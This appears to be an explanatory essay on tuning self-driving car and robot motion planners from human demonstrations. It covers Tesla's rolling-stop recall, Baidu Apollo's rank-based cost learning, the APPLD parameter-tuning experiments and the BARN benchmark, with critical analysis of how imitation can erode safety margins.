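Personal weights make sense if people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether they do, using fifteen students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at an intersection. In the second, they rode as passengers while the car performed some of these tasks in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own.

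The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was their own. They changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own clumsy handling of the simulator. After each task, the students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at an intersection.

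The students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the fifteen preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. However, on each task between 80% and 93% favoured the style they believed was closest to theirs. Preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with perceived style, but perceived style had a correlation of only 0.40 with actual style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving. After riding in a replay of their own driving, one student said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

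The study is small, and its statistics look stronger than they are because the main test treats about sixty comparisons from fifteen people as independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, several students drove more cautiously than the defensive car, so the study couldn't have shown that they wanted a car more cautious than they were. The simulator also didn't move, which may have made high speeds feel tamer.

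Still, if the result holds, a car with personal weights fitted to its owner's demonstrations will drive too aggressively for the owner. A better algorithm for fitting the weights will only reproduce the unwanted style more exactly, and recording more of the owner's driving won't help either. Basu and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of input, and the ratings in their own experiment are an obvious candidate.

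A cyclist beside the car also bears some of the risk of a low clearance weight, without having chosen it. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) proposes that a car should learn from the human drivers around it rather than from its owner. If every car ahead swerves at the same spot, there may be an obstacle that the sensors have missed. If they all drive on the lane markings through a construction site, traffic should probably go there.

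Another of the paper's examples is a place where everyone drives at least 20 miles per hour over the limit. A car that imitated them would be copying a violation, possibly a dangerous one. The car can't tell from the surrounding traffic whether drivers are avoiding a hazard or sharing a bad habit, because in both cases they consistently do the same thing.

### Rolling stops

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign and roll through without stopping. Tesla once offered this habit as an option in its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. A 2021 version let owners choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. The car news site InsideEVs reported that Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, which it described as illegal. According to Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022), Assertive cars also followed more closely and changed lanes more often,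 so one setting combined matters of taste with a breach of traffic law.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

1. The owner had enabled the function in the profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
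3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla released the function on October 20, 2020, and met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it. The day after the second meeting, the company decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. A free software update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crash, injury or death caused by the function, but acknowledged that entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of collision.

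Conditions 4 and 5 depend on what the software detects. A full stop is most valuable when the software has missed someone, because it gives the cameras more time and lets the pedestrian walk past a stationary car. This weakens the argument that a car obeying all seven conditions was more careful than most people who roll through stop signs.

The recall illustrates a hazard for any planner tuned to human driving, because a habit can be common and popular and still be something the manufacturer has to recall. It is not evidence about learned tuning, since neither the filing nor the letter to owners, Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, attributes the function to imitation. The filing describes a function designed to behave as it did, with explicit conditions and a setting to enable it.

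Fitting could produce the same behaviour without anyone choosing it. If a planner has a parameter for its speed at the stop line, and most of the recorded drivers roll across at 5 mph, the fitted value will be close to 5 mph. The fitted version might well be less careful than Tesla's. It would limit rolling to empty intersections only if the planner had features for pedestrians and visibility at stop signs, and if the recorded drivers had limited it in the same way.

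A later Tesla system is a closer example, although it is a neural network rather than a planner with a few fitted parameters. In August 2023, Elon Musk broadcast a test drive of FSD version 12, which learns from videos of human driving. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Kothari doesn't establish why the car failed to stop, but Musk's remark implies that imitation alone had not produced reliable stops.

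During the drive, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5% of humans actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck instead reports the figure as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at all stop signs. Full stops would be rare in the data available to learn from if Elluswamy's version is right, but they could be the norm if Notebookcheck's is. For example, if everyone stopped fully 90% of the time, about 0.5% of drivers would have a perfect record after 50 signs.

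Tesla's other remedy is to select the human driving it learns from. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which Shroff, a member of the project, says "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This should remove a lot of careless driving, but graders may still approve rolling stops, since a passenger might give five stars to a driver who rolls smoothly through an empty intersection.

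### Keeping up with speeding traffic

Tesla has asked European regulators, among other exemptions, to let its cars exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic. Its submission, *Article 39*, which includes data from 2025, describes FSD (Supervised) as a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

The supporting study examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the system had exceeded the speed limit. Tesla reports that the car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases, and almost never drove faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. These figures measure how well the car conformed to other drivers' speeds, so they could be just as good on a road where everyone was driving dangerously fast. A safety argument would have to show that keeping to the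 limit in such traffic causes more harm than matching its speed, but the comparison doesn't include any cars that kept to the limit.

The submission also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD (Supervised) than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. But a human supervises the system and can take over, so the figure describes the person and the software together. Tesla acknowledges that drivers may choose to use the system in easier conditions, and that the comparison doesn't control for weather or traffic density.

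In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports of Teslas breaking US traffic laws with FSD engaged. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and that complaints had reached 62 by December. The complaints included cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Four of the red-light crashes that NHTSA had identified caused injuries. In at least some incidents, the car appeared to stop for a red light and then drive on before it changed. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. That pattern looks more like an error at a particular place than a widespread human habit, and NHTSA had not attributed it to imitation when it opened the investigation.

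In a newer case, a petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis, which operate with an automated driving system, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA opened a review on October 9, 2026, to decide whether to grant the petition. Its summary covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, lists no crashes, and does not explain the alleged speeding.

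## Baidu Apollo: ranking human driving above random alternatives

A manufacturer can keep its cars from learning to speed from human drivers by making the speed limit a fixed rule that tuning can't change. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach in Apollo, the open-source self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The planner treats traffic rules as hard constraints and uses a cost function to decide whether to yield to another car, overtake it or edge around it.

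Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted a cost function for this planner to more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. Hand tuning was too slow because judging each new set of parameters required thousands of driving scenes.

### Choosing a speed

The EM planner picks a path along the road, then decides how fast to drive along it. (The name comes from expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that also alternates between two steps.) It plans the speed on a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the path on the vertical axis. Another car that will cut in 40 m ahead in two seconds blocks a region of this graph. A speed plan is a curve that passes either below the region, which means yielding, or above it, which means getting past first.

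A search over a coarse grid finds the curve with the lowest cost:

cost = w₁ × (departure from reference speed) + w₂ × (acceleration²) + w₃ × (jerk²) + w₄ × (obstacle cost)

The planner sums the first three terms over the whole plan. The reference speed depends on the speed limit, the road's curvature and other traffic rules, and the obstacle cost depends on the distance to every obstacle. A second step smooths the curve under hard constraints. The car may not reverse, it must stay in the region the search found to be free, and its speed, acceleration, braking and jerk have upper limits.

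These constraints apply to the final curve whatever the weights are. But the smoothing step can't reverse the search's earlier choice between yielding and overtaking, so the weights still determine whether the car enters a tight gap.

Fan, Xia and colleagues trained a small neural network to replace the weighted sum. The network scores a trajectory at 18 moments over eight seconds and adds up the scores, with a learned weight for each moment. At each moment it uses 21 features, including speed, the speed limit, acceleration, jerk, position in the lane, distance to the closest obstacle and distance to the stop line. Other features describe the vehicles the car is following, overtaking or edging around.

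### Ranking within a scene

Their method, rank-based conditional inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a human's driving is usually better than most random driving in the same situation. For each recorded scene, the computer samples random trajectories and scores them with the same network that scores the human's. It then adds up a loss over all the random trajectories:

loss = Σ L(V(human) − V(random)), where L(y) = y if y ≥ 0, and L(y) = 0.05y if y < 0

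Fan, Xia and colleagues define V as a reward, which the planner should maximise. But training lowers the loss, which falls as the human's V drops below the others. The printed formula therefore works only if V is a cost, where lower means better driving.

Suppose the human's trajectory has a cost of 4 and three random ones have costs of 3, 6 and 10. Subtracting each random cost from the human's gives 1, −2 and −6, and the losses are 1, −0.1 and −0.3. The random trajectory that was wrongly given a lower cost than the human's has the largest effect on training, while the other two only slightly push the network to widen the gap.

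Unlike maximum margin planning, this method doesn't have to run the planner before each update, which saves a lot of computation over hundreds of millions of scenes.

The method compares human driving only with random alternatives from the same scene, because scenes differ from each other much more than good driving differs from bad. Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s on a highway and 3 m/s in a traffic jam, and in both scenes the human differs from the alternatives only by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead. On the highway, the human leaves 40 m and the alternatives leave 30 m. In the jam, the human leaves 6 m and the alternatives leave 4 m.

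A classifier that pools the two scenes can't separate human from random driving by gap alone, because the random gap on the highway is longer than the human gap in the jam. It can separate them with the formula gap − 1.1 × speed, which gives 7 and 2.7 for the human and −3 and 0.7 for the alternatives. But this formula penalises speed, although the human showed no preference for driving slowly. If the computer instead compares the gaps within each scene, 40 m with 30 m and 6 m with 4 m, speed cancels out.

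Fan, Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with two scenes, each containing one human trajectory and 100 random ones, plotted by two features. The second scene is a copy of the first with every point shifted by the same amount. In each scene alone, the same direction best separates the human trajectory from the random ones. When the scenes are pooled, the best direction changes and is wrong for both.

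In symbols, if a scene adds the same amount c to every trajectory's features f, a weighted sum gives

w·(f(human) + c) − w·(f(random) + c) = w·(f(human) − f(random))

The cancellation is exact only for a weighted sum. Baidu's network has a hidden layer of 15 units, so some of the difference between scenes can still affect the result.

### Tests in simulation and on the road

After filtering out frames with no obstacles or speed changes, the group had 718 million frames of human driving and 2.8 billion random trajectories, or about four per frame. These numbers overstate the variety of the data. If the total was close to 1,000 hours, 718 million frames is about 200 per second of driving, even if the filter removed nothing, so neighbouring frames must be nearly identical.

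The group then tested the planner in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, including stopping, turning, yielding and overtaking. They compared the ranking method with what they call a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a normal GAN, a second network learns to produce increasingly convincing fakes. The version they describe is closer to an ordinary classifier that labels trajectories as human or random, with all the scenes pooled together.

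| Measure | Ranking | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Free of collisions | 100% | 100% |
| Speed below the limit | 100% | 99.49% |
| Forward acceleration or braking below 4.0 | 99.33% | 86.80% |
| Sideways acceleration below 4.0 | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Forward jerk below 6.0 | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways jerk below 6.0 | 82.77% | 82.57% |

The ranking method gave a much smoother ride. The sideways figures hardly differ, probably because they depend heavily on the path, while the tuned function chooses only the speed.

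We can learn very little about the tuning from the collision figures. The classifier's version accelerated or braked too hard 13% of the time and still had no collisions, so the measure doesn't distinguish good driving from poor driving in these cases. The planner's other safeguards may explain why neither version collided. Even if the cases were a random sample of driving, no collisions in 3,400 of them would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,100.

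The classifier's version sometimes broke the speed limit, and its forward jerk was out of range 29% of the time. These results are harder to explain, because the EM planner has hard limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, and a different cost function shouldn't make the car exceed them. The planner's own limits may have been looser than those in the test, or the simulation may have left out the smoothing step. Either way, the hard constraints didn't keep the car within the tested limits, and how well it kept to them depended on the tuning.

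The results table has no row for the hand-tuned cost function that the network was meant to improve on. The network beat a classifier that pools all scenes, which supports the argument for comparing within a scene but doesn't show that the tuned planner is as safe as the old one.

Cars using the tuned function drove more than 25,000 miles on the road between April 2 and July 25, 2018. Fan, Xia and colleagues report "good performance" but don't give a takeover rate. Even with no crashes, 25,000 miles could only rule out a crash rate above about one per 8,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

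By May 16, 2018, the EM planner itself had driven 42,253 miles in 3,380 hours, an average of about 12 mph, in places as crowded as Beijing. The mileage can't serve as the missing baseline either, because it doesn't include a rate of crashes or takeovers.

### Near misses

Most random trajectories are bad driving, so the network can rank the human trajectory above nearly all of them without learning how much room to leave. In the obstacle-passing example, the driver passed at 1.0 m and lost one second, for a cost of 1 + w. A random alternative that passes at 0.4 m and loses four seconds costs 4 + 2.5w. The driver's cost is lower at every positive w, so this comparison doesn't help to narrow w down. An alternative that passes at 2.0 m and loses six seconds costs 6 + w/2, which is higher than the driver's cost at any w below 10.

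Only alternatives that are both closer and quicker than the driver's pass set a lower limit on w, as the 0.5 m pass did. If w is 0.5, the driver's pass has a cost of 1.5 and the close pass has a cost of 1. The driver's pass might still rank second out of 101, consistent with the method's assumption that human driving ranks near the top, but the planner would then drive the close pass because it ranks first.

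Training should correct this by raising w, but the other alternatives can outweigh the close one. Suppose the other 99 are all slow, wide passes like the one at 2.0 m. L multiplies the effect of each by 0.05, but together they push w down about two and a half times as hard as the close pass pushes it up. Slow, close passes would push w up instead. The mixture of random trajectories the engineers choose can therefore affect how much clearance the planner leaves.

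This example is deliberately extreme, and some of Baidu's 2.8 billion samples were surely close calls. Fan, Xia and colleagues also note that engineers can generate difficult scenes for training. Sampling mostly trajectories slightly faster or closer than the human's would teach more about near misses than sampling mostly absurd ones. Another option is to remove dangerous candidates first and use similarity to human driving only to choose among the rest, as Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) do at Motional.

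*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) tuned a rule-based planner by trying 432 combinations of parameters on 800 ordinary eight-second scenes. The tuned planner had a collision rate of 4.6%. The researchers then generated difficult scenes for both the default and the tuned planner to guide further improvements.

Even with the best combination for each ordinary scene, the collision rate would have been 3.2%. The 2023 patent *Neural network approach for parameter learning to speed up planning* describes a system that uses a trained model to set parameters for each scene. In the 2021 experiment, a perfect system of that kind, choosing from those 432 combinations, would have removed less than a third of the tuned planner's collisions. Preventing the rest would have required a better planner or a wider range of parameters.

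### Learned critics for rule-based planners

A learned score can also help choose the parameters of the planner's own formula without replacing the formula. The 2022 workshop paper *Fast Parameter Tuning for Rule-base Planners towards Human-like Driving* does this with a critic, a model that learns from demonstrations to measure how far a plan is from human driving. A computer then searches for the parameters whose plans score best. This took 95.25% less time than manual tuning, partly because the search ran on many processors at once. The abstract also reports a human-like balance between speed and comfort, but no collision figures.

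*Learning-Based Critic for Tuning a Motion Planner of Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2023), a US patent application, describes a very similar method in more detail. The method starts with human drives, for instance by hired professionals, and makes perhaps 1,000 variants of each drive. A variant has the same start and destination but different accelerations in between. In one example, the new accelerations all fall within the range the human used, so the variants should be more realistic than completely random driving.

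The critic learns to give the human's drive a cost near zero and each variant a cost equal to its distance from that drive. The distance is the sum of the differences in speed, acceleration and jerk. Bayesian optimisation then searches for the planner parameters with the lowest total cost over many scenes.

The distance does not depend on the direction of the error. Suppose the human slows down just enough for a pedestrian to clear the crossing. One variant drives 1 m/s faster than the human throughout, and another drives 1 m/s slower. Both are equally far from the human's drive, but only the faster one might hit the pedestrian. The critic has features for nearby obstacles, but its training target does not lead it to rate the faster variant as worse.

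According to the application, the critic can be wrong in rare situations, including cases where bad driving has a low cost. It proposes collecting such cases during tuning and adding them to the training data. This works only if something other than the critic identifies the driving as bad.

*Hybrid Performance Critic for Planning Module's Parameter Tuning in Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2023), another patent application, adds rules for this purpose. Before using the learned score, the critic checks whether the planned trajectory would bring any part of the car too close to an object, run a red light or break the speed limit. If so, the plan gets a score worse than any the learned model can produce, so a plan that copies human speeding can't score well.

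The rules don't cover a pass just outside the distance threshold, and the critic scores such a pass only by its resemblance to human driving. This score can be used to tune parameters including the weight on the safety distance to obstacles.

The penalty for breaking a rule is also finite. If the tuning adds up scores over many scenes, enough small gains in human likeness can outweigh a violation. For example, if the learned score runs from 0 to 1 and a violation subtracts 10, a set of parameters that causes one collision still gets a higher total if it improves the score by more than 0.01 in each of 1,000 other scenes. To prevent this, the tuner would have to reject any set of parameters that breaks a rule in any test scene.

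## One demonstration in a robot maze: tuning a planner as a black box

Xiao and colleagues developed APPLD, a method for tuning planners on small robots. A person steers the robot through a place once, and a computer searches for planner parameters that would have produced nearly the same joystick commands. The drive lasted 52 seconds in the main experiment, whereas Baidu needed more than 1,000 hours of driving to learn its cost function. Unlike Baidu's method, APPLD also doesn't need a list of features.

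The robot was a Jackal, a four-wheeled vehicle with a top speed of 2 m/s. The maze had four areas: a path between curvy walls, a field of obstacles, a narrow corridor and an open space. One of the authors drove the robot through it, trying to be quick and safe. This driver had experience with video games but did not know how the planner worked. The planner was DWA, which picks the best of a set of simulated arcs.

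### Matching commands

Let a be the driver's command at one moment, consisting of a forward speed and a turning speed. Let x be everything the planner had to go on at that moment, including the laser readings and the goal. G(x; θ) is the command the planner would have given with parameters θ. The search looks for the θ that minimises

Σ ‖a − G(x; θ)‖²

over the recorded moments. If the driver commands 0.6 m/s and 0.2 radians per second, and the planner commands 0.5 and 0.5, that moment adds 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 to the sum. The general formula can weight speed errors and turning errors differently, but Xiao and colleagues weighted them equally.

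To find G(x; θ), the computer replays the recorded sensor data to the real navigation software and logs the commands it outputs. The planner issues commands less often than the joystick, so the computer compares each joystick command with the planner's latest one from the past quarter of a second. If there isn't one, it counts the planner's command as zero, because the real robot would halt. Parameters that require too much computation therefore get a worse score.

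The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples a batch of parameter sets around its current best guess and tests them all. It then shifts and reshapes the sampling region towards the sets that did best. The whole search took about eight hours on a laptop.

In *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues had already used the same optimiser to tune a motion planner for a humanoid robot's arm. They scored whole movements and pointed out that a black-box search can optimise for other aims, such as succeeding at the task, along with similarity to a demonstration. APPLD's loss measures only similarity. It has no term for collisions or clearance, so these affect the fit only through the driver's commands.

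### Four sets of parameters

The driver went fast in the open space and slowly in the corridor, and no single set of parameters fits both well. Xiao and colleagues therefore split the recording with CHAMP, a statistical method that detects when the pattern in a series of measurements changes. They gave it the average and spread of the laser distances, along with the driver's commands. It found four segments, each from a different context, and the computer searched for parameters separately for each one.

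The robot must also choose which parameter set to use as it drives. A small neural network learns to recognise the four segments from sensor data, and the robot uses the set that the network has chosen most often over its recent readings. This keeps one odd reading from switching the parameters.

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also fitted a single set to the whole drive.

| Parameter | Default | Single set | Curve | Obstacle field | Corridor | Open space |
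|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed (m/s) | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.59 |
| Top turning speed (rad/s) | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Forward speeds sampled | 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Turning speeds sampled | 20 | 3 | 42 | 53 | 59 | 18 |
| Obstacle weight | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Path weight | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Goal weight | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
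| Inflation radius (m) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Many of the values make sense. In the tight corridor, the planner needs finely spaced turning speeds to find a way through. It combines 8 forward speeds with 59 turning speeds to test 472 arcs at a time, compared with 120 by default. Xiao and colleagues say the low top speed there compensates for the extra computing. In the open space, the top speed is three times the default because the driver went fast.

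They ran each version ten times. The table gives average times in seconds, with a failed run counted as 60.

| Area | Driver | Default | Single set | Four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 12.1 | 30.2 | 55.1 (9 failures) | 9.4 |
| Obstacle field | 9.0 | 12.3 | 60.0 (10 failures) | 7.7 |
| Corridor | 24.1 | 49.5 (8 failures) | 60.0 (10 failures) | 19.1 |
| Open space | 7.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 7.2 |

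With four parameter sets, the robot never failed, and it finished the course in 43 seconds on average, nine seconds faster than the person it was imitating. It was faster because the driver sometimes overshot or stopped and started again. Eight parameters that stay fixed for a whole area can't reproduce a one-second hesitation, so the fit tends to smooth it away. But if the driver had made a steady error, such as taking the entire corridor too fast, the fit could easily have reproduced it with a higher speed limit.

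The comparison with the default settings favors APPLD, because the manufacturer's speed limit is a quarter of the robot's top speed. An engineer tuning the planner for this maze would probably have raised that limit first. Xiao and colleagues did not test expert-tuned settings in the maze.

### A close match that could not drive

In the corridor, the single set matched the driver better than the default did, with a loss of 0.057 against 0.095, but it never got through, while the default did in two of ten runs. The losses varied a lot between replays, so the difference in loss may be chance, but there was no sign in the losses that the single set would do worse. The loss is an open-loop measure, whereas the robot's runs were closed-loop tests.

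A low loss is also easy to get where people drive slowly. The successful runs took 19.1 seconds with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, so the corridor was probably no more than about 4.8 m long, and the driver must have averaged 0.2 m/s or less. If the driver held a steady 0.2 m/s, a planner that never moved would have a loss of only 0.04 for forward speed.

For the same reason, the search could gain little by fitting the corridor well. We can estimate each version's loss over the whole drive by weighting the four areas by the time the driver spent in them. By that estimate, the single set cut the loss from 0.24 to 0.14, and more than 90% of the improvement came from the open space, which took up 14% of the drive. The default settings fit very badly there because they cap the robot's speed at 0.5 m/s. Raising the cap lowered the loss a lot, regardless of how the robot then behaved in the other areas.

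The lower obstacle weight may not be what caused the failures, even though it fell by 90%. With the default weights, an arc that nearly touches a wall, with an obstacle cost of 250, is penalized as much as one that ends 33 map squares off the planned path. With the single set, it is penalized only as much as one that ends three squares off.

But 0.01 is also the default value of this weight in ROS, so many robots presumably use it. The single set also tripled the top speed and cut the number of turning speeds from 20 to 3. Xiao and colleagues say the robot had trouble reaching the goal precisely in the open space because it had so few turning speeds to choose from. This may also explain its performance in the other areas. With three samples, the ROS code for this planner lets a robot that is driving straight either continue straight or curve to one side. It doesn't test any arc to the other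 side unless the robot's range of possible turning speeds is lopsided.

Xiao and colleagues also don't say how many of the single set's 29 failures were collisions and how many were cases of getting stuck, so the failures are strong evidence that a close match to a demonstration can produce a robot that doesn't work, but weaker evidence that it can produce one that hits things.

### What survives a change of parameters

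Xiao and colleagues contrast APPLD with methods that replace the planner with a neural network. APPLD only tunes the planner's parameters, which they say "preserves critical system properties such as safety".

The ROS source code supports part of this. As the planner simulates an arc, it checks the robot's outline against the map at a series of points. If the outline hits an obstacle at any of them, the planner marks the arc invalid and stops scoring it. It multiplies the obstacle cost by its weight only for arcs that pass this check, so it can't choose a rejected arc in this comparison even if tuning sets the obstacle weight to zero. APPLD also doesn't change the robot's outline, its acceleration limits or the route planner, and the Jackal still halts if commands stop arriving.

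However, the guarantee has an exception regardless of tuning. If the planner finds no valid arc, it lets the robot back up slowly, even when the map shows an obstacle behind it. The navigation software also has separate recovery behaviours for a robot that is stuck. With the default settings, these caused the eight failures in the corridor, where the robot got stuck and collided while trying to free itself. Tuning made the system safer in this maze by preventing the robot from getting stuck. Parameters that get the robot stuck more often could make it less safe, because it would rely more often on manoeuvres with weaker protection.

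The collision check also becomes less reliable at higher speeds. The Jackal can keep executing an old command for a quarter of a second before it halts, covering about 12 cm at the default limit of 0.5 m/s and 40 cm at the 1.59 m/s that APPLD set for the open space. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the higher limit it is about ten times as long, but the simulated arc is only about three times as long. Whether the robot can still stop within the arc depends on its brakes and on how many seconds the planner simulates. Because the top speed was one of the tuned parameters, tuning can reduce the protection the hard check provides without changing its code.

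Clearance depends almost entirely on the tuned parameters, since the hard check rules out only contact. For the curve, APPLD cut the inflation radius, the soft safety margin around obstacles, from the default 0.30 m to 0.19 m, and the obstacle weight from 0.10 to 0.04. The planner therefore starts penalizing an arc when any part of the robot's outline comes within 19 cm of an obstacle, instead of 30 cm, and it gives the penalty less weight. ROS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends increasing the inflation radius when a related planner drives too close to walls.

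Xiao and colleagues say the curve's settings keep the robot on the straight planned path, so the nearby walls don't make it swerve. The settings worked in all ten runs. But the paper reports times and failures, not distances to the walls, so we infer the loss of clearance from the parameters. Nobody reported an accident because of it. The other three sets raised both the radius and the obstacle weight, so APPLD doesn't reduce margins everywhere.

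### The hallway robot

The second experiment used a BWIBot, a robot that drives around a university building in Austin every day. Its planner, E-Band, covers the route with overlapping bubbles of free space. Neighbouring bubbles pull on each other as if joined by a rubber band, nearby obstacles push them away, and the robot follows the line through the bubbles' centres.

The same author drove the robot along a hallway for 17 seconds, in smooth, straight lines at a speed suitable for an office. CHAMP detected no change of context, so APPLD fitted one set of parameters, which took about two hours. Xiao and colleagues compared these parameters with the default settings and with the robot's everyday settings, which a group of roboticists had tuned by trial and error over several days.

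| Parameter | Default | Experts | APPLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Top turning speed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Internal force gain | 1 | 3 | 0.52 |
| External force gain | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Costmap weight | 10 | 15 | 15.36 |
| Loss | 0.173 | 0.094 | 0.067 |

APPLD matched the driver best, and Xiao and colleagues also judged that it drove better on the real robot. But the external force gain fell from 2 to 0.04. According to the ROS documentation for E-Band, this gain sets the strength of the forces that move the bubbles away from obstacles. The ROS code multiplies the force by the gain, so these forces became 50 times weaker.

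The internal gain fell too, so the band also resists the push less. A bubble comes to rest when the pull from its two neighbours balances the push from the obstacle. If the band bends by an angle α on each side of the bubble, the pull is 2 × internal gain × sin α. If the planner estimates distances accurately, the push is no larger than the external gain. The largest bend that an obstacle can hold is therefore given by

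sin α = external gain / (2 × internal gain)

This gives about 19 degrees with the experts' settings and 2 degrees with APPLD's. Many bubbles in a row can still add up to a detour, but the band will tend to pull tight around obstacles.

Little in the demonstration favored keeping the force. The driver went straight along a fairly uniform hallway, where a push from the walls could do little except disturb the robot's line. A gain near zero probably fit those 17 seconds well, but it doesn't show how much room the driver would have left around a person or a chair. The experts also wanted the robot to drive in straight lines, but they left the gain at 2, presumably because they knew the robot would meet other things in the building.

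As with DWA, the planner still checks for contact after tuning. If a force would move a bubble into a collision, the code discards the move. If it can't close a gap in the band without a collision, it abandons the band and requests a new route. The force gains don't affect this check. The costmap weight does, because the code uses it to convert map costs into distances, but APPLD's value gives shorter estimated distances than the default, which is more cautious.

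However, the check is cruder than DWA's. It reads the map only at the bubble's centre, which ignores the robot's shape, according to a comment in the code. The corner of a long robot could therefore be closer to an obstacle than the planner calculates. With the default gain, the push from obstacles leaves some spare room that can make up for such errors, but a gain of 0.04 leaves much less.

Xiao and colleagues report no collisions in the hallway, but they also report no test with obstacles added to it. The danger is again inferred from the parameters, though the inference is stronger than for the curve in the maze, because the change is much larger and this robot works among people. If a short recording had shown the driver steering around a chair, dropping the force would have made the planner match the driver less closely. Engineers could also have left the external gain out of the search,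 as Xiao and colleagues did with the Jackal's acceleration limits.

### Outside the demonstrated maze

All of APPLD's successful maze runs took place in the maze where the driver had demonstrated. That is a fair test of what Xiao and colleagues set out to do, since they assume that someone can demonstrate where the robot will work. But the test is small, and ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in four. The hallway test doesn't show that the parameters carry over to a new place either, because that robot got its own demonstration and parameter search.

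In an unfamiliar place, the robot could also choose the wrong set of parameters, because the network that recognises the context has to pick one of the four areas it was trained on, even if the surroundings look like none of them. In APPL, Xiao and colleagues' later general scheme, a learned policy chooses the parameters based on the robot's current situation and its previous parameters, and can learn from human input other than demonstrations.

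A wrong choice matters because the four parameter sets differ widely. If the network mistook a narrow passage for the open space, the speed limit would be 1.59 m/s instead of 0.25, and the planner would test 18 turning speeds instead of 59. Even when the network is correct, the robot switches late, because it keeps the old set until the new one is the most common choice among its recent readings. That delay caused no reported failures in the maze, but a robot that enters a tight passage at full speed has less time to react.

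## The BARN obstacle courses: tuning for places not seen in training

APPLD needs a demonstration wherever the robot will work. Its developers and their colleagues later designed methods that need less human input, or none, and tested them on courses the robot had not seen in training. Most of these courses come from BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation).

### How BARN scores a run

BARN consists of 300 simulated courses, each 5 m square, for the same Jackal robot that drove APPLD's maze. *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (2020) describes how a cellular automaton generates them. It fills some squares of a grid at random, then smooths the pattern over several rounds by filling or clearing squares according to their neighbours. Some courses are almost open, while others leave the robot barely enough room to pass between obstacles. The obstacles don't move, so we can learn little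 from these courses about driving among people.

An unseen BARN course is a new random arrangement of obstacles from the same generator as the training courses, so the distribution shift is mild.

BARN is also the basis of an annual robotics contest. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, give the scoring rule for its third year. A run that hits an obstacle or fails to reach the goal scores zero. Any other run scores

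score = OT / AT, with AT counted as at least 2 × OT and at most 8 × OT

AT is the actual time, and OT is the time the shortest path would take at the robot's top speed of 2 m/s. For a 10 m path, OT is 5 seconds. Arriving within 10 seconds scores 0.5, the maximum, arriving in 20 seconds scores 0.25, and arriving after 40 seconds or more scores 0.125. (Before 2024 the maximum was 0.25, so older scores aren't comparable.)

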